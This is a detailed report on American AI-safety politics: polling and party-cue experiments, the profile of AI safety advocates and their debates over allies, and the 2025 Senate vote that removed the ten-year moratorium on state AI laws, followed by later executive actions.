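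The negative texts mentioned only energy and emissions, but they made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points. Opponents of data centres may therefore help AI safety advocates by making people more worried about AI. But someone who dislikes AI because of its electricity use may not support tests for dangerous capabilities, and the experiment did not measure support for such tests.

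The source of the text clearly changed only one of the many answers, a preference between ordinary and AI-enabled refrigerators. Messengers may still matter in AI politics, because the unnamed scientist and unnamed news outlet had no party, union or congregation behind them. Brodeur and colleagues also did not report results by party, so any difference in how Republicans and Democrats responded to scientists could have gone unnoticed.

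### What happens when Trump is the messenger

A party cue gives voters a reason to change their minds that is unrelated to a policy's merits. Political scientists had struggled to separate loyalty to a party from belief in its ideas, because Republican leaders usually take conservative positions and Republican voters usually agree with them. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope used Trump's contradictory statements on issues such as immigration, guns, health care and the minimum wage to separate the two.

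BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes a survey that assigned about 1,300 Americans to three groups. One group answered questions about policies without hearing Trump's views. Before giving its opinions, a second group learned that Trump had supported the liberal position, for example that he wanted a minimum wage above $10 an hour. A third learned that he had supported the conservative position. A loyal follower of Trump might become more supportive of a higher minimum wage after learning that he favored it, but a voter guided by conservative principles should not.

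Many people followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. The effect was strongest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principle does.

This is a problem for a coalition that relies on MAGA voters while Trump opposes binding AI rules. The voters Bannon hopes to recruit resemble those who followed Trump most readily in the experiment. They may also be easier to sway on AI than on abortion or guns, since most people have thought about it less. But the same result means that if Trump endorsed a testing law, he could persuade conservatives who would not accept it from a Democrat or an AI researcher. A coalition therefore has good reason to avoid framing its campaign as opposition to him.

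Several things could weaken Trump's influence on voters' views of AI. Many voters do not seem to know where he stands. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 percent said she would have done about the same on AI regulation. That was the largest such share for any policy in the survey, and Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to say it. Republicans also hear from Hawley, Bannon and others who disagree with Trump, whereas Barber and Pope tested his endorsement on its own. They also asked about general policies, and Republican opposition to data centres suggests that local effects can outweigh his position.

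The candidate experiment by the Institute for Family Studies does not settle this question. Red-state Republicans disliked candidates who supported preemption, but the experiment did not tell them that Trump supports it too. Some of their opposition might have disappeared if they had known. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, named Trump as a sponsor of preemption in a poll, but it asked only Democrats that question and used the same wording for all of them. There was no comparison group that heard the question without his name, so the poll cannot show how much his name affected their answers.

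Researchers could easily repeat the earlier design for AI, because Trump's record is again contradictory. They could tell one group of Republicans that he called warnings about AI a hoax, another that he asked companies to submit their models for government review, and a third nothing, then ask all three their opinion of compulsory testing. The second statement concerns a voluntary review, so it would be a weaker cue than an endorsement of compulsory testing.

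### Arguments about China and other costs

Opponents of regulation can answer any message about danger by saying that China will not slow down. Support for rules held up in the Change Research survey when respondents were given this argument, but all 2,702 of them received it, so the survey cannot show how many supporters the argument drove away. A pollster could find out by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample.

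Voters can also find an argument persuasive without accepting its conclusion. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey in which people were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties favoured five proposals to regulate AI and a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In the Engagious groups, most of the conservative men who worried that American rules would not bind China supported a binding international agreement. They were only a handful of people, however, and most Republicans in the much larger Fox News poll wanted the United States to regulate AI independently.

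Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 percent and beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. But the ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17. Advocates who want development stopped and advocates who want it tested could therefore both cite the poll, although voters preferred testing to a ban. None of the three questions mentioned China or economic costs.

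Researchers can measure such preferences more precisely by asking people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method and found that left-leaning and right-leaning people differed only modestly on whether they preferred government regulation or self-regulation by companies. People who saw AI mainly as a risk favored safety over innovation considerably more than others did. The modest gap between left and right suggests that the two sides might agree on much of a bill's content, although left and right are not the same as Democrats and Republicans.

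### Economic and cultural identity

The best chance of uniting unions and conservatives may lie in how people see themselves when they think about AI. A churchgoing warehouse worker could respond to AI as a worker whose job is at risk or as a Christian worried about the family. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered an experiment to test whether the identity people have in mind affects their responses. Some participants reflect on an economic group they belong to, some on a cultural group, and the rest on neither. They then divide $100 between four organisations that address different consequences of AI, and give their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

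Siyu Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people between August and November 2026. The registry entry, last updated in September, contains no results. Even with 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect only differences in response between identity groups of about half a standard deviation or more. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that would be roughly 25 percentage points, larger than most of the class gaps in national polls, so a null result would not mean that identity is unimportant. The outcomes also do not include rules for frontier models, so AI safety advocates would learn more from a clear effect about finding allies than about passing their own bill.

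### Combinations nobody has tested

None of these studies randomly varies the position attributed to Trump to measure how Republicans respond to binding AI rules. None compares voters' responses to the same warning when it comes from a pastor, a union leader, a Trump ally or an AI researcher. No randomised test with American conservatives has compared the argument about China with the most effective messages, which were about jobs and children, or with the story of an AI system that escaped its developers' control.

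The largest omission in these studies is class. Like the polls, they do not compare Republicans with and without degrees, and an experiment would need an even larger sample than a poll to do so. To estimate the difference between the two groups' responses to a Trump cue to within 5 points, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of four groups (graduates and non-graduates, with and without the cue). That is about 6,000 Republicans, nearly as many people as the Institute for Family Studies interviewed altogether. With a margin of 10 points, about 1,500 people in total would be enough, which a union federation or a well-funded safety group could afford.

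## Who AI safety advocates and progressives are, and their debates over allies

Few AI safety advocates are politically or socially similar to the conservatives and voters without college degrees they hope to persuade, and this has led to a long argument about which allies to seek. Progressives have also argued about whether they take AI seriously enough to lead workers on the issue.

### Politics, education and place

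There is no complete list of AI safety advocates, so surveys can't sample them at random, and the most useful surveys date from 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. About 55 percent called themselves at least somewhat progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. Most were under 30, and 84 percent were men. On a questionnaire about moral values, they gave little weight to tradition and a lot to compassion.

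Four of the 125 respondents, about 3 percent, were conservatives. If the sample were random, the true share could be from about 1 to 8 percent, but Berg and colleagues found nearly everyone through a post on an online forum. They gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. One training programme, AI Safety Camp, received $1,480 of the $3,720 donated, so people connected with it may be overrepresented. The survey is more than two years old, and much conservative interest in AI has developed since then.

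A larger survey covers effective altruists. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents worldwide, of whom 70 percent leaned left, 12 percent were in the centre, 7 percent were libertarian and 4.5 percent leaned right. A quarter of respondents were vegan. About four in five named a university they had attended, and nearly 30 percent of those had been to one of the world's top 25.

In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, only 34 percent of respondents lived in the United States, so its figures on politics describe American effective altruists only roughly. About 12.8 percent of all respondents, more than a third of those in the United States, lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington or New York. Washington's share has grown since the early surveys, perhaps because more members work on policy. About one in five American respondents belonged to a local group, so the movement has little organisation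 in most of the country.

Conservatives may also be more likely to leave. When the researchers tried to match 2022 respondents with 2024 respondents, they found no match for about 85 percent of those on the right or centre right, compared with about 75 percent of those on the left or centre left. The right-leaning group had only 79 people, and some unmatched people may have skipped the 2024 survey or used another email address.

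This profile makes it harder for advocates to reach conservatives. They have few colleagues who can tell them how an argument will sound in a Baptist church or at a Republican county meeting. Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychologist long active in the effective altruism community, says that many people on the left never approach MAGA supporters because they assume MAGA supporters are too stupid to understand AI safety. The imbalance also makes the community a convenient target. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, points out that no elected Republicans are effective altruists, so the tech right can attack effective altruists without offending anyone in its own party.

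How much contact people have with voters who lack degrees depends mostly on where they live and work. A researcher in Berkeley does not work alongside warehouse workers and usually meets them, if at all, through a union or a church. However, people can still influence an audience unlike themselves. The Republican state legislators surveyed in 2021 valued academics' advice on AI's ethical and social questions.

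### Expert advice or a mass movement

Some advocates conclude that they should stick to what they do well, which is doing research, advising officials and helping to draft bills. Specialists keep their influence as long as neither party sees them as opponents. Opposition to chemical and biological weapons has stayed largely outside party politics in the United States, and these advocates hope that AI safety can too. If they demanded a halt to AI development, they could lose officials' trust without making a halt more likely.

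Supporters of a mass movement respond by pointing to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied only to very large or costly models. It would have required their developers to publish safety plans, undergo annual outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Leading AI companies still fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. These supporters argue that if companies resist even moderate rules, advocates gain nothing by asking for little and need enough public pressure to make stronger rules politically possible. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* also calls it optimistic, if not naive, to bet on technocratic rules with real force.

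The veto is good evidence that expert advice was not enough in California. It is weaker evidence that a mass movement would have succeeded, because the bill had already passed the legislature and nobody knows whether street protests would have changed the governor's mind.

Many in the AI safety community doubt that they could build a movement. They have little experience of activism and few ties to people who have it, and a clumsy campaign might discredit the cause. In 2026 one supporter complained that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. Those who want a movement reply that they can learn from experienced organisers, including animal welfare campaigners whom many effective altruists already know, and that a peaceful campaign is more likely to have no effect than to do harm. They point to a new coalition in Pittsburgh that has recruited two unions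 of about 1,000 members each. Its other members include a student effective altruism group and a university Democratic club, so it has had more success so far with organised workers than with conservatives.

A more serious risk is that larger partners will decide what the movement demands. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Transformer noted that the bill never defined "safe" and that Ocasio-Cortez, unlike Sanders, did not mention human extinction when presenting it. It called AI safety advocates "a very junior partner" in this alliance, because environmental and labour groups have more lobbyists and voters. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has accused established AI safety groups of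 being too cosy with AI development.

One reader of the article replied that advocates need to earn people's trust. The reader argued that most people who join such campaigns want cheap electricity and secure jobs, and that neither demand conflicts with rules to prevent catastrophe. They listen to Sanders on extinction because he has fought for things they already cared about and nobody suspects him of advertising AI. On this view, advocates should help with the populists' causes first and expect populists to listen to them later. That is plausible, but advocates would have to spend effort on measures that many of them think would do little for safety, with no guarantee that their allies would help them in return.

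### A bargain with the tech right

Leicht draws the opposite conclusion from the weakness of AI safety advocates, urging them to accept federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules on frontier models. He made this argument in an essay written after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the White House, had already made a similar proposal.

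Leicht argues that the tech right offers the president expertise, business connections and money but hardly any votes, whereas Christian conservatives and populists worried about jobs can deliver votes in states that Republicans need. The tech right therefore gets its way on subjects that few voters notice. For example, the super PAC Fairshake succeeded on cryptocurrency because politicians lost little by giving in. Voters are starting to notice AI, however, as they connect it with jobs, children and electricity bills. Leicht expects the tech right to face growing opposition inside its own party, which would give it a reason to make peace with AI safety advocates.

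He thinks the advocates also have a reason, because populists would probably replace the tech right. He believes the populists understand the technology poorly and would restrict AI sales to other countries and slow its use at home. He also values the disagreement between the two groups, because as long as the White House leans towards the tech right and Republicans in Congress lean towards the populists, outsiders can sometimes use one group to stop the other.

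Leicht concedes that people who believe slowing AI down would make it safer have little reason to accept this, since the populists would slow it more. Even those who share his hopes for the technology may doubt that the tech right would keep a bargain. David Sacks was publicly attacking effective altruists at the time, although populists and labour groups were more hostile to the industry. Leicht argues that effective altruists were a convenient target, because Sacks could not treat worries about jobs or children with the same contempt without starting a fight with powerful Republicans. If so, the hostility is a tactic that could end when it stops being useful. Leicht suggests that both sides start by holding back from attacks on each other.

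Later events have supported Leicht's diagnosis more than his proposal that advocates accept preemption of state AI laws in exchange for binding safety rules. Voters have become more hostile to data centres, including in Republican areas, much as he predicted. But Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws without offering such rules in return, so the administration was trying to get by pressure what Leicht wanted advocates to trade. In spring 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she was open to the White House's legislative framework. According to Transformer, negotiations still faced serious obstacles, partly because the White House had so rarely made concessions. A deal on preemption would also drive away most of AI safety advocates' other potential allies, since blocking it is the cause that unions, child-safety groups and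 populist conservatives most clearly share with them.

### Conservatives who speak for themselves

Other advocates want conservatives to organise against dangerous AI for their own reasons and in their own language. One left-wing supporter of AI safety wrote that he did not want to pretend to be conservative or make conservatives pretend to be leftists. The two camps would support each other's work without merging or agreeing on a common message. Neither would have to fake its views, which voters might notice, but AI safety advocates would have no control over what their allies say.

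The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), reposted from The Verge, describes a confrontation at the September 2025 National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of nationalist conservatives. Miller rose from the audience and told Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, that the AI industry had virtually no beliefs in common with national conservatism.

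In his own talk that day, Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of it on the last four because he had found many people oddly unconcerned about extinction. He compared self-copying AI systems to uncontrolled immigration, and said that a basic income paid to everyone by companies would be a massive welfare state that would destroy the family. He called for a worldwide end to superintelligence development, backed by treaties. Many AI safety organisations would support the treaties, though few would use those comparisons.

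An effective altruist later asked Miller whether it was manipulative to talk as if he shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he was an agnostic who accepted gradual genetic selection, but sincerely opposed replacing humanity with machines. His answer addresses the charge of dishonesty on the main point, but also shows how easily a speaker who adapts to an audience can seem to share more of its beliefs than he does.

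### Conservatives or AI ethics campaigners as allies

The Verge's report set off an argument among AI safety advocates about whether national conservatives or AI ethics campaigners were closer to them. Some said the ethics camp was clearly closer because its members could support technical safety research and stronger oversight of companies, and already opposed talk of an arms race with China. They argued that most of the conservatives' complaints, such as sexualised chatbots, censorship and the decline of religion, had little to do with losing control of AI, and that nationalists who want America to leave the United Nations seemed unlikely to support international limits on computing power.

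Advocates who want to stop the development of superintelligence were less concerned about their allies' motives. They argued that an ally only has to help stop it. One compared such alliances to the World War II alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. These advocates also thought conservatives had far more power in Washington than the ethics camp did.

Sceptics replied that an alliance needs lasting shared interests. If Trump praised AI, or a company built a chatbot with conservative opinions, much of the MAGA movement's hostility to AI might disappear. Some sceptics trusted religious groups more, especially the Catholic Church, because their beliefs about human dignity do not depend on one politician. Miller reasonably asked one sceptic how many MAGA supporters he had talked to about AI. But Miller's own support is weak evidence that the alliance could work, since he had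 followed AI for decades and belonged to the AI safety community before he spoke at the conference.

The experiments on party cues support the sceptics' worry about Trump, while the polls on data centres suggest that Republicans do not follow him on every issue. Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that the groups that agree most with AI safety advocates are also the most useful allies. AI ethics campaigners may agree with them on more policies, but they mainly influence Democrats, who already support most AI rules. A conservative who agrees on one testing bill can bring Republican votes that the bill needs to pass the Senate. AI ethics campaigners are probably the better partners for drafting rules and watching how companies behave.

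AI safety advocates and progressives would have to settle old grievances to work together. Many ethics scholars object that predictions of superintelligence advertise AI companies' products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at the University of Cambridge and has spent decades discussing advanced AI with left-leaning academics, says critics regularly call him a useful idiot for the industry. On the progressive side, Catherine Bracy complains in *The Critics are Right* that AI safety groups seem to save their harshest criticism for progressives. She runs TechEquity, which leads a California coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, economic justice, consumer and privacy groups.

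Relations between AI safety advocates and AI ethics scholars show some signs of improving. Safety advocates increasingly discuss surveillance, unemployment and the concentration of power, subjects they once tended to neglect, and some ethics scholars have become more willing to consider catastrophic risks. Both groups could support outside audits and incident reports without agreeing on which harm matters most. They still disagree most deeply about how capable AI can become, a question that also divides progressives.

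### Whether the left dismisses AI

In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to take AI seriously. He argued that left-wing intellectuals treat AI as a fraud and so have little to say about governing it, while on the right, both populists such as Bannon and the industry's allies at least agree that the technology is real.

Much of his evidence comes from magazines. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, all of which describe chatbots as machines that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. He traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender. In 2021 she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that put words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Bender argues that a model that learns only from text cannot connect words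 to the things they describe, however much it improves.

Kagan-Kans objects that people cannot judge what a system can do from a simple description of how it works. Carbon dioxide, for example, warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, even though it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. Likewise, predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text may force a model to form something like a picture of the world. Developers now also train models to work through problems step by step and to give answers that people prefer.

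He is right that the two questions are separate, because a system could lack understanding in Bender's sense and still replace a clerk or break into a computer network. His essay is weaker as a portrait of the left, because he chose the quotations himself and did not count how often such magazines publish other views. He also names important exceptions, including Sanders, the Biden administration in its last years, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on AI regulation. He concludes that the left's politicians are doing better than its intellectuals, so his charge applies mainly to writers and academics.

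Critics also dispute Kagan-Kans's view that left-wing warnings about jobs are contradictory. One such warning comes from the novelist Cory Doctorow, who says that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with AI that cannot do the work. Kagan-Kans finds it odd to fear a technology that does not function, but an employer can profit from a bad replacement if it is cheap and customers have nowhere else to go. Kelly Hayes's podcast interview with the technology writer Brian Merchant, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, starts from the idea that a technology may not have to work particularly well to remake the world.

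Merchant wrote the best-known reply to Kagan-Kans, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, which points out that Transformer has ties to effective altruism. Bracy says he makes a strong case that the left currently owns the issue. In a July 2026 interview, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, raised a difficulty for Merchant's position. If companies are only using AI as an excuse for job cuts they wanted anyway, and the technology then disappoints, the problem might pass quickly. Capable AI would do more lasting damage to workers' bargaining power. The left cannot entirely avoid the question of how capable AI is, because the answer affects whether workers mainly need protection from bad management or a new source of income.

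Some progressives still expect a collapse. Jutel (2026), in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, calls the industry a monstrous waste of money and resources. Sanders's economic plan, by contrast, assumes that AI will make a great deal of money. According to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, he would tax the largest AI companies in newly issued shares, giving the public a 50 percent stake worth an estimated $7 trillion. The New York Times opinion column *The left need sharper AI politics* criticizes left-wing talk about AI for lacking a consistent theme, and this disagreement partly supports that criticism.

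Bracy mostly sides with the critics, though for a different reason. She thinks it hardly matters politically whether human-level AI is near, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for it. Progressives have advanced policy in California, she writes, but they talk to the public in abstractions such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about people's children, their relationships and the dignity of their work. She changed her view of the subject at a meeting of left-wing and right-wing groups that the Future of Life Institute organised, where a mother spoke about a child who had died after an encounter with a chatbot. Bracy wants progressives to keep criticising corporate power, but to connect that criticism with what people fear losing and to describe a better future that AI could bring.

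### Claims about working-class voters

Everyone in these debates claims to know what working people want or need from AI policy, but they offer little systematic evidence.

Kagan-Kans says the left is abandoning the people it has historically defended, just before what might be the greatest loss of jobs in history. His evidence about voters is thin. He quotes Bores saying that constituents tell him they worry about AI's power and never dismiss it, but Bores represented a district in New York City. Kagan-Kans also cites a survey of political consultants, rather than working-class voters, in which 44 percent of Republicans used AI daily for work, compared with 28 percent of Democrats.

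In national polls, most people without degrees expect AI to reduce job opportunities and think the government does too little to regulate it, and Democrats are more worried than Republicans. This is evidence against the idea that left-wing scepticism has made ordinary voters complacent. Polls differ on which party voters trust more on AI, so there is no good evidence that the populist right has won the issue.

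Merchant's claims about workers draw on interviews with hundreds of them. These interviews are more direct evidence than magazine quotations and can show how a manager uses AI to speed up work or make it cheaper, but they can't show how common such experiences are or how the workers will vote. Aftermath, a website about video games and internet culture, argued in reply to Kagan-Kans that people of all political views dislike AI that businesses force on their workers. The distrust of employers in the Groundwork poll fits that claim.

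Bracy claims that ordinary people respond more to family and human dignity than to economic structures, based on her own experience and the success of conservative speakers. Polling partly supports her claim. In a Quinnipiac poll, people without degrees were less likely than graduates to say that the leaders of AI development did not represent their interests, so an attack on those leaders may suit a progressive audience better than a working-class one. Messages about harm to children also did well in tests. But messages about jobs did well too, and many voters agreed with Senator Hawley's attack on a rich elite, so progressives may need to use plainer words more than they need to change the subject.

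Leicht makes the least popular claim, that populist protections would hurt the workers they are meant to help. He argues that if American firms adopt AI slowly, foreign workers who use it will take their business, so workers would be safer with tools that make them more productive. He gives no evidence that workers believe this economic forecast. If AI safety advocates accepted Leicht's bargain, they would have to defend it to less-educated workers, few of whom expect AI to improve their jobs.

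## The campaigns against federal preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. AI safety advocates, who were debating which allies to seek at the time, opposed the provision, as did Republican governors, unions and the populist right. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not preempted state AI laws.

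### How the Senate came to remove the moratorium

Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget reconciliation bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass the moratorium without any Democrats. Opposition formed slowly because few people had noticed the provision. According to Transformer, Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about it when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have voted no.

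The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. To satisfy it, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to broadband funding. His committee released its text on June 5, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, and attached the condition to $500 million in new grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, but the broadband condition gave opponents a new argument. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), groups warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme.

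State officials wanted to defend their own laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI. The moratorium would have undone it, and Texas legislators would not meet again for two years. She wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the moratorium, although she wanted regulation in Texas to stay light. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported the bill but not the moratorium. Legislators from all 50 states and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. A Republican senator could now oppose the moratorium by siding with officials at home, without seeming disloyal to Trump.

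Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society groups against the moratorium. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* also names the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives, and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm among the opponents. Union leaders and religious conservatives spoke against it, and parents who had lost children appealed to lawmakers. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first to demand its removal. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee gave the majority leader, John Thune, a letter making the same request. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed it too.

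Steve Bannon gave airtime to the conservative activist Mike Davis, who urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. By Davis's own count, 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, according to a copy on TechYes of a report by The Verge. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Davis also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

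In the last days of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness without consent, and other deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Advocacy groups said Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists because of a loophole. Bannon and Davis offered to support Blackburn if she left the deal. She withdrew on Monday evening and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it shortly after 4 a.m. the next day.

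### Coordination and parallel campaigns

Most of the coordination took place within each political camp. Demand Progress organised civil society groups, Sanders led the governors, and Bannon and Davis discussed strategy with Senate staff. Obsolete reported that advocates were also working to keep every Democratic senator opposed. The clearest cooperation across party lines was between Blackburn and Cantwell, who introduced the amendment together.

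There is little sign that Bannon's campaign and the progressive groups had a common plan, although both were trying to persuade Senator Blackburn at the same time. The groups gave her an objection to the text, and the populists offered her protection from criticism on the right for abandoning a deal with a fellow Republican. Both could be useful without consulting each other. They would have had more reason to talk if they had been trying to pass a bill, since they would have had to agree on what it said.

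AI safety organisations took part but did not lead. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* lists AI safety advocates among those who called the moratorium a gift to an industry avoiding accountability. Two bipartisan groups that want AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, also followed the fight closely, but it is hard to connect any senator's vote to their work. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a LessWrong forum post, a writer worried mainly about advanced AI concluded that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". Events support that judgement, since Blackburn bargained over children and artists and the governors wrote about state powers. Fear of catastrophe gave AI safety advocates a reason to join but does not explain the Senate's vote.

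### What the 99–1 vote measures

The vote greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own moratorium, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who, according to the LessWrong post, was voting against all amendments on principle. Republicans in Congress were trying to revive the moratorium less than five months later.

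Senators' positions before the outcome was clear are a better guide to the size of the committed opposition. The amendment needed 51 votes, so even with all 47 Democrats it needed four Republicans. Hawley, Paul, Blackburn, Collins and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had rebelled or sponsored the amendment, which would have brought the total to 52. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also expressed concerns, and their votes would have made it 54. Just after the compromise collapsed, a reporter quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* counted only three likely Republican opponents of the moratorium, which would have left the amendment one vote short. Davis replied that there were more. The committed opposition was therefore probably between 50 and 54 senators.

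The other Republicans seem to have joined once they expected to lose. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Transformer that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Cruz then backed the amendment, saying many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to The Hill, as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Senators gained nothing by going on record for a provision that was about to fail and that 17 Republican governors opposed.

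The opposition was still powerful, because Republican leaders had few votes to spare. The whole budget bill passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. If one more Republican had voted against it because of the moratorium, the bill would have failed. Leaders therefore had good reason to drop the provision even if most of their members liked it. Opponents of preemption will have less leverage over a bill that Republicans care about less, or one that can pass with votes to spare.

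### Why the opponents held together

Groups opposed the moratorium over states' rights, child safety, jobs or catastrophic risk, and none had to decide whether the laws the others supported were wise. In Sabatier's terms, they agreed on one decision without sharing beliefs about how government should treat AI.

It is much harder to write a law that most of these groups would help to pass. Suppose a federal bill required tests for dangerous capabilities and, in return, stopped states from regulating frontier models. Some AI safety advocates would accept it. Unions would get nothing for their members, and conservatives who object to Washington overruling the states would still oppose it. The sponsors could add protections for workers, but might then lose Republicans who had accepted the tests.

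Supporters of preemption can also try to divide the opposition with exemptions. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise nearly did this by offering to protect children and artists, which might have satisfied Blackburn, the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic, while leaving labour and frontier-model laws unprotected. It failed partly because advocates studied the wording within hours and persuaded her that the exemptions were weak. With a better-drafted exemption for child safety, the compromise might have survived, and AI safety advocates would then have lost some of their most effective partners.

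After the defeat, Cruz tried to make the dispute partisan. Newser reports that he blamed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had made the same objection. The charge was difficult to sustain because there were so many of them. Advocates who want to keep AI from becoming a party issue have reason to recruit state officials before a senator has to choose a side.

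### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Because senators can filibuster that bill, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, 41 of them could block it, and Democrats had 47. Opponents still faced a risk, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and few senators want to be responsible for stopping it.

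Trump said nothing specific about the moratorium during the summer, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), although Cruz claimed that Trump supported the five-year version. By November Trump was openly pushing to stop state regulation, but Weigel found Republicans split over it, and Congress did not adopt the language. This is modest evidence that Trump's support was not enough to unite Republican officeholders on preemption. The outcome in Congress is a poor test of his influence, because the language would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate even if every Republican had followed him.

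Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the portion of federal broadband money not spent on building networks. Cruz had tried to write the same kind of pressure into the budget bill. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

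The administration nevertheless put pressure on individual states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have hastened the change, but businesses had also objected to the original law from the start.

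The administration also opposed a Republican bill in Utah. The bill, by state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican state senator in the June primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent. His win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI rules and still win easily among Republican voters, though one local primary cannot establish that AI decided the result.

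ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law that year, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had requested a veto.

### Federal proposals in 2026

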